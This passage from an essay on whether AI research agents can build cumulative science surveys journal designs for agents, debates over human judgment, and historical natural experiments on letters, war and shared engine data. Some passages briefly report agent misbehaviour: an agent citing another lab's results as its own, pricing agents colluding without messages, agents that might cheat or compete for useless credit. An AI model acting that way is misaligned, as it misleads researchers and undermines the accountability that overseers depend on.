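Törnberg, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, proposes a way around the problem that Station illustrates. Experimenters would run populations of agents with the same models, tasks and resources, and change only the rules. Historians can't do this, because countries with different institutions also differ in their people, wealth and past. Experimenters could require agents in one population to review papers in order to publish, and make reviewing voluntary in another. They could then plant errors in manuscripts and count how many each population caught.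 They could also vary several rules at once, since a rule that works well alone may fail in combination with another.

He would measure what a population can do separately from whether it keeps to the goals and limits humans set, because a rule could improve one and damage the other. His seven principles supply rules to try, and come from research on how communities manage shared resources, how groups arrive at reliable beliefs and how organisations work.

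| Principle | Possible rule for research agents | Question to test |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal contribution | Operators earn the right to submit papers by providing good reviews | Do reviews improve, or do agents just go through the motions? |
| Accountable authority | Editors hold power only while they perform well, and authors can appeal | Does power collect in a few hands? |
| Separate functions | Reviewers judge whether a claim is sound, and others decide how much attention it deserves | Are results more reliable, and can the parts still coordinate? |
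| Independent perspectives | Reviewers with different operators and models record their views before comparing them | When do diversity and sharing help to expose errors? |
| Criticism and correction | Replications earn rewards, and corrections reach later work that relied on the claim | Does constant scrutiny correct errors or mostly add noise? |
| Human direction | People set the goals, and agents choose the methods | Can people set goals without discouraging unexpected discoveries? |
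| Adaptation | People revise the rules after watching how agents respond | How do formal rules and informal habits interact? |

Several of these rules depart from human practice for reasons specific to agents. Journals used to select papers for importance as well as soundness, partly because space was limited. Törnberg thinks machines can navigate a much larger literature, so every sound result, including failures, could enter the record. He also doubts that reputation will restrain an agent that its operator can copy or replace. He would instead hold the operator responsible and record which model did the work.

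Törnberg has built five of the principles into MoltJournal, a not-for-profit journal that agents use through a software interface. Its rules are in a machine-readable constitution, and a public log records its activities and decisions. That makes the journal easy to study, but his paper gives no results from it, and he declares an interest as its designer and operator. Chenhao Tan's group is testing a looser design, Agent4Science. The UChicago Data Science Institute describes it as a social network where agents share, review and debate papers, while humans configure the agents.

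### Copying the failures of human science

Institutions modelled on human science may reproduce its faults, and Asaria and colleagues acknowledge two. Early success attracts further success regardless of merit, which sociologists call the Matthew effect, and incentives favour small, safe advances over risky ones. They say the Matthew effect will appear in Research City as soon as reputation affects funding. A possible remedy is to draw lots among proposals close to the funding line.

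Some institutions also depend on limits that agents don't have. A human scientist proposes only a few projects a year because a proposal takes weeks to write. In Research City, one small call for proposals drew nearly a hundred. The designers could charge for applications or cap the number from each lab, but they have not decided which. Törnberg raises the same problem for journals, since agents can produce papers faster than anyone can reliably review them.

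The scientific paper may be a poor format for agents to copy. *Agent-Native Research Artifacts for AI Scientists* argues that a paper turns a branching investigation into a tidy story and leaves out the failed experiments and rejected hypotheses. Human readers tolerate this, but an agent that has to reproduce and extend the work needs the omitted material, including routine implementation details. Research City avoids part of the problem by keeping negative results and the arguments for declined projects.

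Other designers copy human rivalry on purpose. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open-source language models, describes a simulated community of ten research agents that share code and write papers together but also compete for priority, attention and resources. The simulation ends when one agent reaches a target, which may be credit for papers, public engagement or coins. It is meant to generate training data on collaboration and rivalry, which agents working on isolated tasks never show. Models trained on such data might become better collaborators, but they might also learn to compete for credit that is of no use to them.

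Formal rules also cover only what their designers thought of. In one Research City project, an agent listed the jobs running on the shared computers, mistook another lab's experiment for its own earlier work and cited the results. The labs had separate identities but shared the same machines. Rules against contact may not prevent collusion either. Applicants and judges in the city never exchange messages, but Asaria and colleagues point to experiments in which pricing agents kept prices above the competitive level even though they could observe only one another's prices.

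The designers of Research City answer the whole objection by saying that an artificial community is easy to change. They could run the same calls again with a different mixture of agents, whereas no human funder can rerun a decade with twice as many risk-takers. They describe the present settings as first guesses, and one already looks doubtful. The judge of boldness scored proposals about 12 points out of 100 lower than the other two judges. Either the agents propose too little bold work or the judge is too harsh, and the designers could find out which by having a milder judge score the same proposals.

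## The view that human institutions must keep the final judgment

Nobody can say whether Research City's judge of boldness is too harsh without an idea of how much risk good research should take. People who hold the third view think human communities must keep making such judgments, no matter how much of the research AI agents do. Some want a person to answer for every mistake, and others fear that researchers will stop understanding their own subject.

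### Polanyi's republic of science

The classic account of scientific judgment is Polanyi's (1962). *The Republic of Science* tries to explain how scientists who each choose their own problems manage to work together. Polanyi compares them to helpers who must finish a giant jigsaw puzzle quickly. If each helper takes a share of the pieces away to work on alone, few will fit together. Giving each helper a full duplicate set is only a little better. The helpers do best when they work in sight of one another, because they can all see what becomes possible each time one of them fits a piece. A director who planned every move would make the whole group as slow as one person.

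Scientists follow the puzzle by reading published results. Polanyi thinks that without them they would soon run out of problems worth solving.

The helpers in this comparison don't have to be human. Agents with a shared record can see the whole puzzle sooner than any reader of journals, and Asaria and colleagues use the same reasoning to argue against planners. The case for human judgment comes from another part of Polanyi's essay, where he explains how scientists decide what deserves a place in the puzzle.

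Polanyi says scientists judge a contribution by its plausibility, value and originality. The first two criteria favour conformity, while originality rewards dissent. To illustrate the test of plausibility, he describes simple experiments published in 1947 by Lord Rayleigh, a distinguished physicist, in which hydrogen atoms seemed to pass astonishing amounts of energy to a metal wire. Physicists could find no fault with the experiments but ignored them and didn't try to repeat them, and Polanyi thinks they missed nothing by doing so.

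No scientist knows enough to make such judgments across all of science. But each can judge some neighbouring specialties, whose members can judge their own neighbours, so a common standard spreads from astronomy to medicine. No one person holds the resulting opinion, and its authority is "established between scientists, not above them". Polanyi had seen a central body try to improve on this. In 1945 the committee that distributed university grants in Britain asked the Royal Society for lists of neglected subjects. Polanyi helped compile the chemistry list and found it vague and trivial. The exercise ended a year later with almost no effect on the universities.

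Agents may not need the chain of neighbours, since a model trained on the literature of every field has some competence in all of them. But the chain also keeps judgments independent. A physicist and a chemist who agree about a result have reached that view through different training, whereas a thousand copies of one model may all give the same opinion because they are the same model. That would come close to the central authority that Polanyi warned against. This is a reason to want judges who differ from one another, but some of them could be other models.

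Polanyi's stronger argument for human judgment is that nobody can write the standards down completely. Scientists learn them by working with a master, as apprentices learn a craft. A model can probably learn a good deal of them from text, but only as they stood when its training ended. Polanyi expected each generation to revise the standards. Agents would need some way to do this too, and people would need to be able to tell whether a change had made the standards worse.

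### Science as a way of reaching agreement

Cosmos Institute's essay *AI and the Republic of Science* applies Polanyi's ideas to AI. It describes an imaginary planet covered with robotic laboratories that read one another's papers instantly and produce a result worthy of a Nobel Prize every week. The institute thinks the planet would still lack the social practice through which people settle what counts as knowledge. On this account, people do so through peer review, replication and debate, which a faster method of finding true statements would not replace. Polanyi even wrote that "there are no mere facts in science", since a claim becomes a scientific fact only when scientific opinion accepts it.

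It is true by definition that agents can't produce knowledge without human scientists if knowledge means whatever those scientists have accepted. But somebody who thinks that agents can do without institutions has no reason to adopt that definition.

The institute takes a better argument from the philosopher Karl Popper, who imagined an induction machine that discovers the laws of a simple artificial world by observing it. Its builders must first decide what counts as relevant or similar in that world, so their choices shape everything the machine finds. Developers' choice of training goals shapes what a model finds in the same way. This supports human judgment at the start of research, but it gives people less reason to insist on approving the results. A funder such as Research City's mayor could set the aims and leave approval to others.

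The essay leaves open whether agents are tools or citizens of the republic. Human scientists earn a hearing through doctorates, publications and citations, and other researchers then adjust their own work in response to their results. If researchers start responding to agents' results like this, the agents will have gained some of a citizen's influence without having earned it this way. If agents remain tools, it matters a great deal who owns them and for what purpose.

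### Contributors whom nobody can punish

The argument from accountability doesn't depend on how anyone defines knowledge. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm*, a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, briefly argues that science has changed how it checks work before, most obviously when it adopted peer review, but that the earlier methods all assumed human contributors "who could be questioned and sanctioned". According to the paper, that assumption doesn't hold for AI agents.

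Sanctions matter because referees check so little. A referee rarely repeats an experiment and mostly trusts that the author did it, partly because an author caught inventing data can lose their career, a threat that doesn't apply to an agent. The position paper warns of results that no person can verify and of "accountability vacuums" in which nobody is responsible for the results. It proposes reforming the institutions by making agents' work observable by default, developing checks that can keep pace with the output, and recording clearly who or what contributed each part.

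Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, argues that agents can't be authors because nobody can hold them morally responsible for what they contribute, and that it is a mistake even to call them scientists. In Pennock's view, the people who use agents must oversee them carefully, disclose what they did, and answer the questions and concerns of other scientists and the public.

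Agents are in one respect easier to question than people, because an operator who has kept the full record can see every program an agent ran, whereas no editor can see everything a human author did. An operator can also withdraw an agent that cheats, but this deters nobody unless some person or company loses by it, which is why Törnberg wanted to hold operators responsible. The argument therefore shows that a person or an organisation must be accountable for each result, but not that a person must have judged the result correct.

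Answering questions about a piece of research takes some understanding of it, so in practice the two are hard to separate. Alpöge's incomplete grasp of his own Riemann proof matters less because anyone who doubts the proof can rerun the checker. Gusev and Bernal Neira cannot rely on such a check for the parts of their agents' output that Lean has not verified. If scientists took Pennock's duties seriously, they could publish only as much as they had time to defend, which would slow research most in fields where computers can check little of the work.

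### The Fields medallists' declaration

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result. Three days later, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, issued a declaration. Terence Tao, one of the 25, published it on his blog as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). According to Howlett, in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*, Tao had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI a few months before, but had become much more worried about AI companies' race to build autonomous systems.

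The medallists accept that AI can now solve major open problems, but they object to companies using these problems as benchmarks. They say this harms mathematics because the companies' goals and those of mathematicians are "severely misaligned". In their account, a famous problem is a landmark that shows how well mathematicians understand the surrounding territory. A solution used to be a sure sign of new ideas, which other mathematicians would then discuss and simplify for years, until a student could learn them from a textbook and, perhaps centuries later, everyone could use them.

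The medallists write that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for this understanding, and that producing true-or-false answers ever faster could destroy the conditions that give rise to new ideas. They object to hurried announcements that leave no time to isolate the new methods or cite earlier work properly. They also fear for what they call the human transmission chain, since they believe ideas conceived by AI would never become "fully alive" without mathematicians willing to develop them. They grant that AI could speed up real mathematical study, and their declaration proposes no ban or specific rules.

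More than 7,200 people had signed by 16 September. An earlier statement, the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, warned that automation might cause a permanent loss of broader understanding of the field.

Timothy Gowers, himself a Fields medallist, agrees in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (2026) that people learn from working on a problem even if they fail. When he was about eleven, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem and instead discovered some useful facts about sequences of differences. But he doesn't accept that understanding is every mathematician's goal. He says some mainly want to solve problems and value understanding as a means to that, while for others it is the reverse. He thinks having both has been good for mathematics.

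Other critics thought the medallists had been too easy on their own profession. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, pointed out that universities have long judged mathematicians by counting their papers. He argued that mathematicians built institutions that reward output, so they can hardly blame machines for being good at producing it. The computational biologist Lior Pachter agreed with the charge against the companies but added that mathematicians had not nurtured students and ideas with the care the declaration describes (Pachter, 2026, *Align AI and Mathematics*).

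These criticisms weaken the declaration's defence of existing institutions more than its warning. A community that already values output over understanding will probably find it harder to resist a flood of output.

### How computer scientists absorbed a machine's result

Six weeks later, on 26 October 2026, OpenAI published a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis that one of its models had found, and Anthropic released its own soon after. This gave theoretical computer scientists a chance to try the long process that the medallists described.

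The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether *n* variables can be set to true or false so that every condition in a list is satisfied, where each condition involves three of the variables. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999 that every method of solving it takes at least 2 to the power *cn* time, for some fixed *c* above zero. OpenAI's algorithm reduces the exponent to about *n* log log *n* / √(log *n*), which is smaller than *cn* for any fixed *c* above zero once *n* is large enough. Many proofs that other problems are hard had assumed the hypothesis.

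Within two days, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a simpler follow-up proof that gave up the best possible bound, and Bernardo Subercaseaux had noticed a consequence for another standard model of computation. In Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the theorist Lance Fortnow recommended reading O'Donnell's version first. He added that the algorithm gives nothing new for problems such as the travelling salesman, and that results which relied on the hypothesis may still be true. Fortnow considered it safe to assume that the hypothesis was "toast", though he had not verified the proof, which came with a Lean version.

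OpenAI had planned for some of this. *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* described the company's manuscripts as "raw research data" and said OpenAI had asked outside experts to organise groups to understand them. Impagliazzo and Paturi agreed to work with Ryan Williams to study the refutation of their own hypothesis.

In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Stefan Szeider calculated from the settings in OpenAI's paper that even the better version of the new algorithm simply tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. That number has more than 39,000 digits, so no computer could store an input large enough to benefit. OpenAI's paper had not given this threshold. Szeider also confirmed that the statement checked in Lean was a correct version of the intended result, with a slightly weaker bound.

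About a month after the announcement, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an elementary, self-contained proof of only 18 pages. Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, quotes their statement that the main ideas were their own but they had used ChatGPT extensively to learn about the problem and explore possible constructions.

The medallists had hoped for this kind of treatment, and it took weeks instead of years. People contributed by finding out which parts of the argument were essential and what the result was good for. Fortnow's confidence shows that others could rely on the result without waiting for people to certify it. But the case was unusually favourable, with a famous problem, a precise statement and experts eager to start. Few people will compete to simplify an unknown agent's forty-fifth paper on thermodynamics. ChatGPT also had a part in the 18-page proof, so it is hard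 to treat simplification as work that only people can do.

### Whether results can accumulate without human understanding

The definition of cumulative research doesn't require a person to understand the results. In principle, agents could spend years proving theorems, storing them and using them to prove others without anyone reading them. The blogger profbachman complains in *The Leiden Declaration* that the Leiden signatories never say whether mathematicians should reject a formally verified proof that no human understands, or what role it should have if they don't reject it.

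Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, would let others build on such proofs. In the other response that Proofs and Prompts published, he calls understanding "in some sense, a luxury". He points out that mathematicians routinely use theorems they don't fully understand, and that the proof classifying the finite simple groups runs to thousands of pages, more than any individual can fully absorb. That is a fair description of how mathematicians work, but those who use a theorem on trust can usually find somebody who understands the part they need.

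The mathematician Henry Cohn gives the most developed reply in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (Cohn, 2026). He argues that understanding and usefulness are inseparable, because people who lack crucial understanding can't work out what they need to know. Outsiders who ask a mathematician a question seldom choose the one whose answer would help them most, and a bare answer is seldom what they need. Cohn writes that a discovery nobody else masters remains "just words on a page". His example is Shinichi Mochizuki's purported proof of the ABC conjecture, which, even if valid, has had little of the hoped-for impact because the wider community has not been able to follow it.

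However, Mochizuki's readers were human. Agents might easily follow a proof that people can't understand, in which case his example shows only that results have to be intelligible to whoever builds on them. Cohn also criticizes current models for explaining their solutions badly, with needless complications and long calculations. This is a serious fault, but a better model could correct it.

His argument is much harder to reject when people want to use what agents find. An engineer who knew only that Lean had verified a faster algorithm for 3-SAT might expect it to solve practical problems sooner, but it would be no faster on any input that a computer could hold. The proof was correct, but verifying a proof doesn't show what the result is useful for. An agent could have done Szeider's calculation, and perhaps explained it too, but that would have helped only if someone knew to ask and could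 understand the answer. In medicine or engineering, a similar misunderstanding could hurt people.

Polanyi is harder to cite in support of human control over the direction of research, because he thought that nobody could steer science towards useful ends, however well they understood it. In January 1945 he and Bertrand Russell were asked on the radio for a technical use of relativity, and neither could think of one. The first atomic bomb exploded a few months later. Understanding the theory had not let them predict its use, so human understanding does not guarantee human control. But it did let other physicists recognise what they were building. Without it, people would also have to rely on the agents' account of what was being built.

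## Whether institutions caused cumulative progress in the past

All three views assume that the old institutions caused cumulative progress. But a town with many scholars who wrote letters probably also had money, schools and good roads, and these might have produced inventors even without the letters.

Nobody can rerun the seventeenth century without the Republic of Letters, so economists look for natural experiments. These are events that changed some people's access to knowledge more than others' for reasons unrelated to their research, as a postal reform or a war can. If the more and less affected groups had been developing alike before the event and then diverged, the event is a likely cause.

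### Cheaper letters

In 1635, a reform opened England's existing postal network to the public. *The Rise of the Knowledge Economy* (Cervellati, Lazzaroni and colleagues, 2026) studies the effect using about 56,000 letters that roughly 9,000 people wrote between 1570 and 1769. It compares how letter-writing changed in places the reform affected more and places it affected less. The reform substantially increased correspondence, especially between scholars and professionals, and people wrote more about useful knowledge. Biographies of the period suggest that the reform also affected innovation.

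The routes existed before the reform, so nobody had laid them out to suit the scholars who benefited from it. However, civil war broke out in England seven years after the reform and hit some regions much harder than others. Families and libraries were also more likely to keep letters from people who became famous, so the surviving letters may exaggerate the change in places that later produced well-known scientists.

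Melillo, Pascali and colleagues (2026) study all of Europe from 1600 to 1850 in *The Republic of Letters and the Rise of the West*. Their natural experiment relies on noble families, whose members introduced one another to scholars. For each aristocrat, they found the nearest relative who was already corresponding with the Republic when the aristocrat was born. They measured how far a letter would have to travel by post along the chain of relatives between the two. Because they kept the family tree fixed, this distance changed only when postal routes changed. Cutting it from 1,000 kilometres to 100 made an aristocrat about twenty times as likely to join the Republic in a given decade, starting from odds of about one in a thousand.

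The economists next divided Europe into squares, each one degree of latitude by one of longitude, and studied those where new postal routes had brought the local nobility closer to the Republic. About three decades after first contact, these squares had nearly twice as many inventors and nearly twice as many applied scientists, such as engineers, mapmakers and agronomists. The economists controlled for each square's general access to the post.

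The doubling is from a very low base. By the paper's calculation, 10% more letters add 0.045 applied scientists to an average of about 0.055 per square, or one extra scientist for every 22 squares. The scientists counted are also those recorded in Wikipedia or its sister database Wikidata, and corresponding with Voltaire may have made a provincial engineer more likely to be recorded.

There are also statistical reasons for caution. The estimate is about ten times as large as one from a plain comparison of squares with more and fewer letters. Melillo and colleagues suggest that the surviving letters are an incomplete measure of contact, and that each letter mattered more in remote places than in Paris or London. But the new postal routes predict a square's letters only weakly, with a test statistic between 8 and 14, below the usual threshold of about 16. The same method also estimates the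 letters' effect on the number of applied scientists twenty years before the letters were sent. That effect should be zero, but the estimate is half the size of the later effect. Its margin of error includes both zero and the whole of the later effect, so the number of applied scientists in these places may already have been growing.

Letters about technology and science had the strongest link with later applied scientists, while letters about religion or philosophy had no detectable link. This favours the letters as an explanation, because their subject should matter less if general prosperity explained the whole link.

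Britain made postage cheap in 1840, two centuries after the English post opened. Letters had cost more the further they went, but the new Penny Post charged one penny to send a letter anywhere in the country. Scientists used the post heavily. David Brewster, who worked on optics, told the photographic pioneer Henry Fox Talbot in 1837 that his last letter had been "so crammed with Science" that it had no room for a question about literature.

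*A Penny for Your Thoughts* (Hanlon, Heblich and colleagues, 2022) traced who cited whom in the *Philosophical Transactions* in the decades before and after the postal reform. Before the reform, scientists cited each other less when postage between their towns was expensive. About 70% of that gap disappeared afterwards. The comparison allows for changes in how much each town published and how often others cited it, so a boom in Manchester science, for example, could not produce the result. Citations are a record of contact between scientists, but they don't show that the papers got better.

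Patents come closer to measuring new technology, and the effect on them was small. Towns whose access to correspondents improved by one standard deviation more than usual produced 2.2% to 3.3% more patents in the following decade. The result is significant only at the 10% level and appears only after the economists control for other differences between towns, such as population. They also left out London, which produced far more patents than anywhere else.

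A few per cent is much less than a doubling. Both estimates could be right, since by 1840 people had journals and railways as well as letters, and cheaper postage added less than first contact with the Republic of Letters had. The earlier estimate could also be too high, and its statistics are too weak to rule that out.

### Losing contact with the frontier

The First World War reduced scientists' access to each other's work by dividing them into an Allied camp and a Central camp. The Central camp was led by Germany, whose scientists had won more than 40% of the Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry. Journals from the other side arrived very late, and conferences were restricted to one camp or not held. After the war, Allied scientists prolonged the separation with a boycott.

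Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, followed publications in 160 leading journals from 1900 to 1930. The share of citations going to recent research from the enemy camp in World War I fell by about 85%, relative to research from home. Citations to the enemy's prewar papers did not fall in the same way, so most scientists were probably unaware of the new work rather than refusing to cite it out of patriotism.

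To measure the damage, the economists compared fields that had depended on the best foreign research, such as American biochemistry, with fields that had depended on research from their own country, such as American biology. After 1914 the biochemists' output fell by about 30% relative to the biologists'. Scientists who lost access to the top 1% of research suffered at least twice as much as those who lost access to the top 3% or 5%. Fields cut off from foreign work also produced less research worthy of a Nobel nomination and fewer new scientific terms that later turned up in patents.

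A war can harm research in other ways. Iaria and colleagues checked more than 6,500 obituaries and found that scientists who relied on foreign research did not die in greater numbers. The results also hold without chemists, who did most of the weapons work, and after allowing for anything that affected a whole field or a whole camp in a particular year. The war interrupted journals, conferences and personal contact all at once, so it is harder to tell which loss mattered most.

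The wartime split between scientists counts against the claim that agents need to inherit the literature only once. Each camp still had everything published before the First World War and continued its own research, but this did not make up for missing the other camp's new discoveries. A company whose agents read only its own results might lose out in the same way, unless they worked fast enough to rediscover what its competitors knew.

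### Materials that biologists could trust

Reading about an experiment is sometimes not enough to build on it. A biologist may need the same cells as the original laboratory, and must know that they are correctly labelled. Biological resource centres collect cells, microorganisms and DNA, check their identity, preserve them and send them to other laboratories.

Furman and Stern (2006), in *Climbing Atop the Shoulders of Giants*, asked whether these centres make research more cumulative or merely collect material from important research. They found that the centres do collect such material, since papers whose materials ended up in a centre had nearly twice as many citations as comparable papers even before the deposit. Anyone who simply compared citations would have attributed this earlier difference to the centres, and the same error could lead people to overestimate the effect of a prestigious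 journal or society.

To separate the two effects, the economists studied whole collections that moved to a major centre because the scientist in charge had left or the host institution had run short of money. These reasons had little to do with the merits of any single item. After the move, citations to the associated papers rose by just over 50% to more than 125%, depending on the estimation method, and the gain grew over time.

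Cheaper access seems to explain part of the gain, since it was smaller for materials that the centre sold at higher prices. Certification may explain another part. Papers by authors outside the United States gained more, perhaps because other biologists had been less sure of their materials. Furman and Stern call this evidence suggestive, and foreign materials may just have been harder to get before. Citations also don't measure how much research would have happened anyway using cells from elsewhere.

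### Cornish pumping engines

The steam engines of Cornwall show in more detail how sharing results can make a technology cumulative. The county's copper and tin mines flooded constantly, and the coal to run the pumps had to come by sea from Wales. Mine owners therefore cared how much water an engine could raise with a given amount of coal. Engineers called this the engine's duty, the number of pounds of water it could lift one foot on one bushel of coal. A bushel was 84 pounds (Nuvolari, 2001, *Collective Invention during the British Industrial Revolution*).

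An engine with a duty of 26 million could raise about 43,000 pounds of water from a mine 600 feet deep on one bushel of coal. An engine with a duty of 100 million could raise about 167,000 pounds. Nuvolari collects the following figures.

| Engine | Duty, in millions |
|---|---|
| Newcomen's engine as John Smeaton improved it, 1772 | 9.45 |
| James Watt's first pumping engines | 18 |
| Watt's engine once he had settled its design | 26 |
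| Cornish engines around 1821 | 28 on average, 47 for the best |
| Cornish engines by 1844 | over 50 on average, over 100 for the best |

Watt's engine saved a great deal of coal by using a separate condenser, which he patented in 1769. Parliament extended the patent to 1800. He and his partner, Matthew Boulton, charged the mines a third of the money they saved on coal compared with a Newcomen engine, and refused to license improvements by others. When the Cornish engineer Jonathan Hornblower built an engine that used the steam in two stages, they obstructed his attempts to perfect it. Some mines put up engines without a license, but the courts upheld the patent in 1799. After it expired, no one in Cornwall ordered another engine from Boulton and Watt.

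The end of the patent did not by itself bring progress. For about a decade, mine owners enjoyed no longer having to pay and neglected their engines. Then in 1811 a group of mine managers started a monthly report on the engines at work in the county, listing each engine's design, operating procedures and duty. Joel Lean, a respected mine manager, compiled it, and after his death his family continued *Lean's Engine Reporter* until 1904.

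Engineers could now see which designs did best, which they needed because no theory of the time could predict how an engine would perform. They made small changes to parts such as boilers and valves, checked the figures and copied what worked. The gains were so gradual that the engineer William Pole, writing in 1844, found it hard to say who had made which improvement. Most engineers also stopped taking out patents. Nuvolari reports in *Data for engineering design* that Cornwall's share of British steam patents fell from 9.38% in the years up to 1812 to 0.89% between 1813 and 1852, even though the county led the world in pumping engines during the later period.

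The economist Robert Allen called this pattern collective invention, in which rival firms freely share technical information and each improves on the others' designs. He found it among the ironmasters of Cleveland, in northern England, who told one another how their blast furnaces performed. Cornish investors had a particular reason to share because many owned parts of several mines.

Duty might have risen even without the *Reporter*, because two other things changed at about the same time. In 1812 Richard Trevithick built a high-pressure engine that became the standard Cornish design, and he left others free to copy it. Copper mining was also expanding quickly, so the mines kept buying new engines on which engineers could try out ideas. But much of the improvement came from hundreds of later adjustments to Trevithick's engine, which would have been hard to compare without common figures.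 That is a reasonable case that the *Reporter* helped, though evidence from one county with no control group can't establish how much of the rise it caused.

Publishing the figures did not convince people elsewhere. In 1838 an engineer named G. H. Palmer calculated from the accepted theory of heat that no steam engine could exceed a duty of 44 million. The best Cornish engines had already passed that, so he concluded that the figures must be wrong, but the error was in the theory. Many manufacturers in the north kept Watt's low-pressure engine until the late 1840s. In 1855 a Manchester association took the *Reporter* as its model, but it attracted only a small portion of steam users.

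### Wages, coal and craftsmen

Allen also offers the best-known alternative to Mokyr's account of the Industrial Revolution. He argues that Britain adopted the steam engine, the spinning jenny and other machines because its labour was expensive and its coal was cheap. Machines that burned coal to save labour paid for themselves in Britain but lost money where wages were low. On this account, people developed new knowledge because they could profit from it.

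Mokyr replies that Britain and other parts of Europe innovated in many industries, with very different costs. The Cornish case suggests that both men are partly right. Expensive coal explains why Cornwall wanted efficient engines more than Lancashire did, and perhaps why the Manchester association failed to spread. But Cornish coal had been expensive long before 1811, so its price can't explain why duty began to rise steadily just then.

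Others doubt that science mattered much. The economic historian Peer Vries, reviewing one of Mokyr's books in *A Market for Ideas?* (2017), reports Deirdre McCloskey's view that science made no difference to most of the economy until the twentieth century. Vries thinks this goes too far but has his own doubts, because parts of Italy and central Europe took part in the Enlightenment without industrialising early. He also notes that sustained growth began decades later, and that craftsmen made many of the first industrial inventions, often with no connection to enlightened thinking.

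Mokyr accepts much of this, but replies that science did help with the steam engine and gas lighting, and that a habit of experiment and rational argument had spread well beyond scientists. He also argues that craftsmen without any theory would soon have reached a limit. Evidence from Cornwall partly supports him. Engineers there more than doubled the duty of their best engines without a sound theory, but Nuvolari finds diminishing returns after about 1846.

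The natural experiments can settle only part of this dispute. High British wages can't explain why postage affected citations between some pairs of towns more than others, or why American biochemists fell behind American biologists. But local wages or coal prices could still distort the comparison of squares across Europe. Melillo and colleagues also cite earlier work showing that French cities with more subscribers to the *Encyclopédie* industrialised more. This suggests a link between learning and industry, though the subscriptions may reflect how educated a town was rather than cause its success.

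None of these effects is large enough to explain the Industrial Revolution, but cumulative research only requires that knowledge grow. Allen could be entirely right about why manufacturers bought machines even if letters and journals made it easier for researchers to build on one another's work. Even in Melillo and colleagues' data, the effect on merchants, bankers and entrepreneurs was less certain than the effect on inventors and became detectable only after three decades. They point out that turning knowledge into businesses also took credit and property rights, which scholars' letters could not supply.

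### What guilds achieved without publishing

Craftsmen had accumulated knowledge for centuries before anyone printed a scientific journal. In much of Europe they belonged to guilds, associations of the masters of one trade in one town. A master took on apprentices for several years and taught them as they worked beside him. Many guilds inspected their members' goods, and some required a candidate to produce a masterpiece before he could set up on his own. Techniques in trades such as glassmaking and clockmaking improved over generations in this way, mostly without written descriptions.

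Guilds had institutions for transmission, certification and accountability, but they disclosed very little. They often tried to keep their methods from outsiders, and historians still argue over whether guilds did more to pass on new techniques or to keep out people who might have introduced them. A craft without written records could also lose a skill if the last masters who knew it died without apprentices.

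This history counts against the claim that research can be cumulative only if people publish. Guilds were not hostile to evidence, and any customer could see whether a clock kept time. A company that copies its agents, with all they have learned, is like a guild that can train apprentices in seconds and never loses a master. It would avoid the guilds' worst weakness but could be just as secretive, and outsiders would then learn as little from it as most people learned about glassmaking.

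### Functions with and without evidence

The evidence is strongest for institutions' role in transmitting knowledge. The studies of the postal reforms and the war all support this role, and those of the resource centres suggest that preserving materials matters long after the original paper. These studies can't separate the effect of reading a result from that of knowing the person who found it, since letters and conferences provide both. They also compare more access with less in a world that already had scholars, books and universities, so none of them shows what research would have looked like without institutions.

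There is much less evidence for certification. The resource centres made materials both cheaper to obtain and more trustworthy, so the estimates only hint at how much the trust mattered. Palmer's mistake shows why certification can matter. He had the Cornish figures but learned nothing from them because he didn't believe them.

The *Engine Reporter* is evidence that disclosure helped cause progress. There is little evidence here about the race for priority, because no study tested a change in the credit that scientists received for publishing first. The guilds show that a trade can improve while disclosing little, but not whether it would have improved faster by disclosing more.

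The evidence on the division of labour is indirect and mixed. After 1914, the titles of papers from the two sides in the First World War grew less alike, which suggests that contact had made their research more similar. But in Cornwall, where everyone could see everyone else's results, a few engineers kept building two-stage engines alongside the standard design, so sharing may reduce variety without eliminating it.

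None of these studies tests accountability. They don't compare researchers who could lose their careers for fraud with researchers who could not, or work that someone had to answer for with work that no one did. Perhaps human institutions should keep the final judgment, but these natural experiments are not evidence for that. The function with the best historical evidence is also the one that agents seem able to perform with the fewest resources.

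## Whether agents build on one another's results

Agents that share an archive can retrieve one another's results with almost no effort, but the archive can still fill up with papers that nobody uses.

Agents' research is cumulative only if later work gets further because of earlier results, and counting papers can't show that. Rising scores are weak evidence too, because a group that makes enough attempts will keep breaking its own record even if its members never read one another's work, just as the longest of a hundred throws usually beats the longest of ten. The best test is to give some agents access to earlier results, withhold it from others, and keep everything else the same.

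### A preprint server for agents

*AgentRxiv* (Schmidgall and Moor, 2025) tested whether agents build on one another's results by giving them a server where they could post papers and search those of others, modelled on the sites where scientists post papers before review. Each "laboratory" was a pipeline of agents with job titles such as postdoc and professor. It was assigned to find better ways of prompting GPT-4o mini, a small language model, to solve MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Before each new study, the laboratory read five papers by humans and five by agents. In the comparison run, it could read only the human papers.

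| Set-up | Agent papers written | Best accuracy on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini with no special prompting | none | 70.2% |
| One laboratory, no access to agent papers | 40 | 73.8% |
| One laboratory, access to its own earlier papers | 40 | 78.2% |
| Three laboratories sharing their papers | 120 | 79.8% |

On this task, later work got further because of earlier work. Without access to the agent papers, the laboratory barely improved after about its tenth study. With access, it kept improving and ended up solving 22 more problems. Three more runs with access averaged 77.4%, so the lead probably wasn't due to one lucky run. The agents also took up earlier techniques without being told to, merging two early prompting methods into a new one and publishing second versions of others.

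Sharing between laboratories mostly saved time. The three laboratories together reached 76.2% after seven papers, while the single laboratory needed 23. But they cost about $280 to run, compared with $92 for the single laboratory, partly because they sometimes tried the same idea at the same time. They finished eight problems ahead of the single laboratory.

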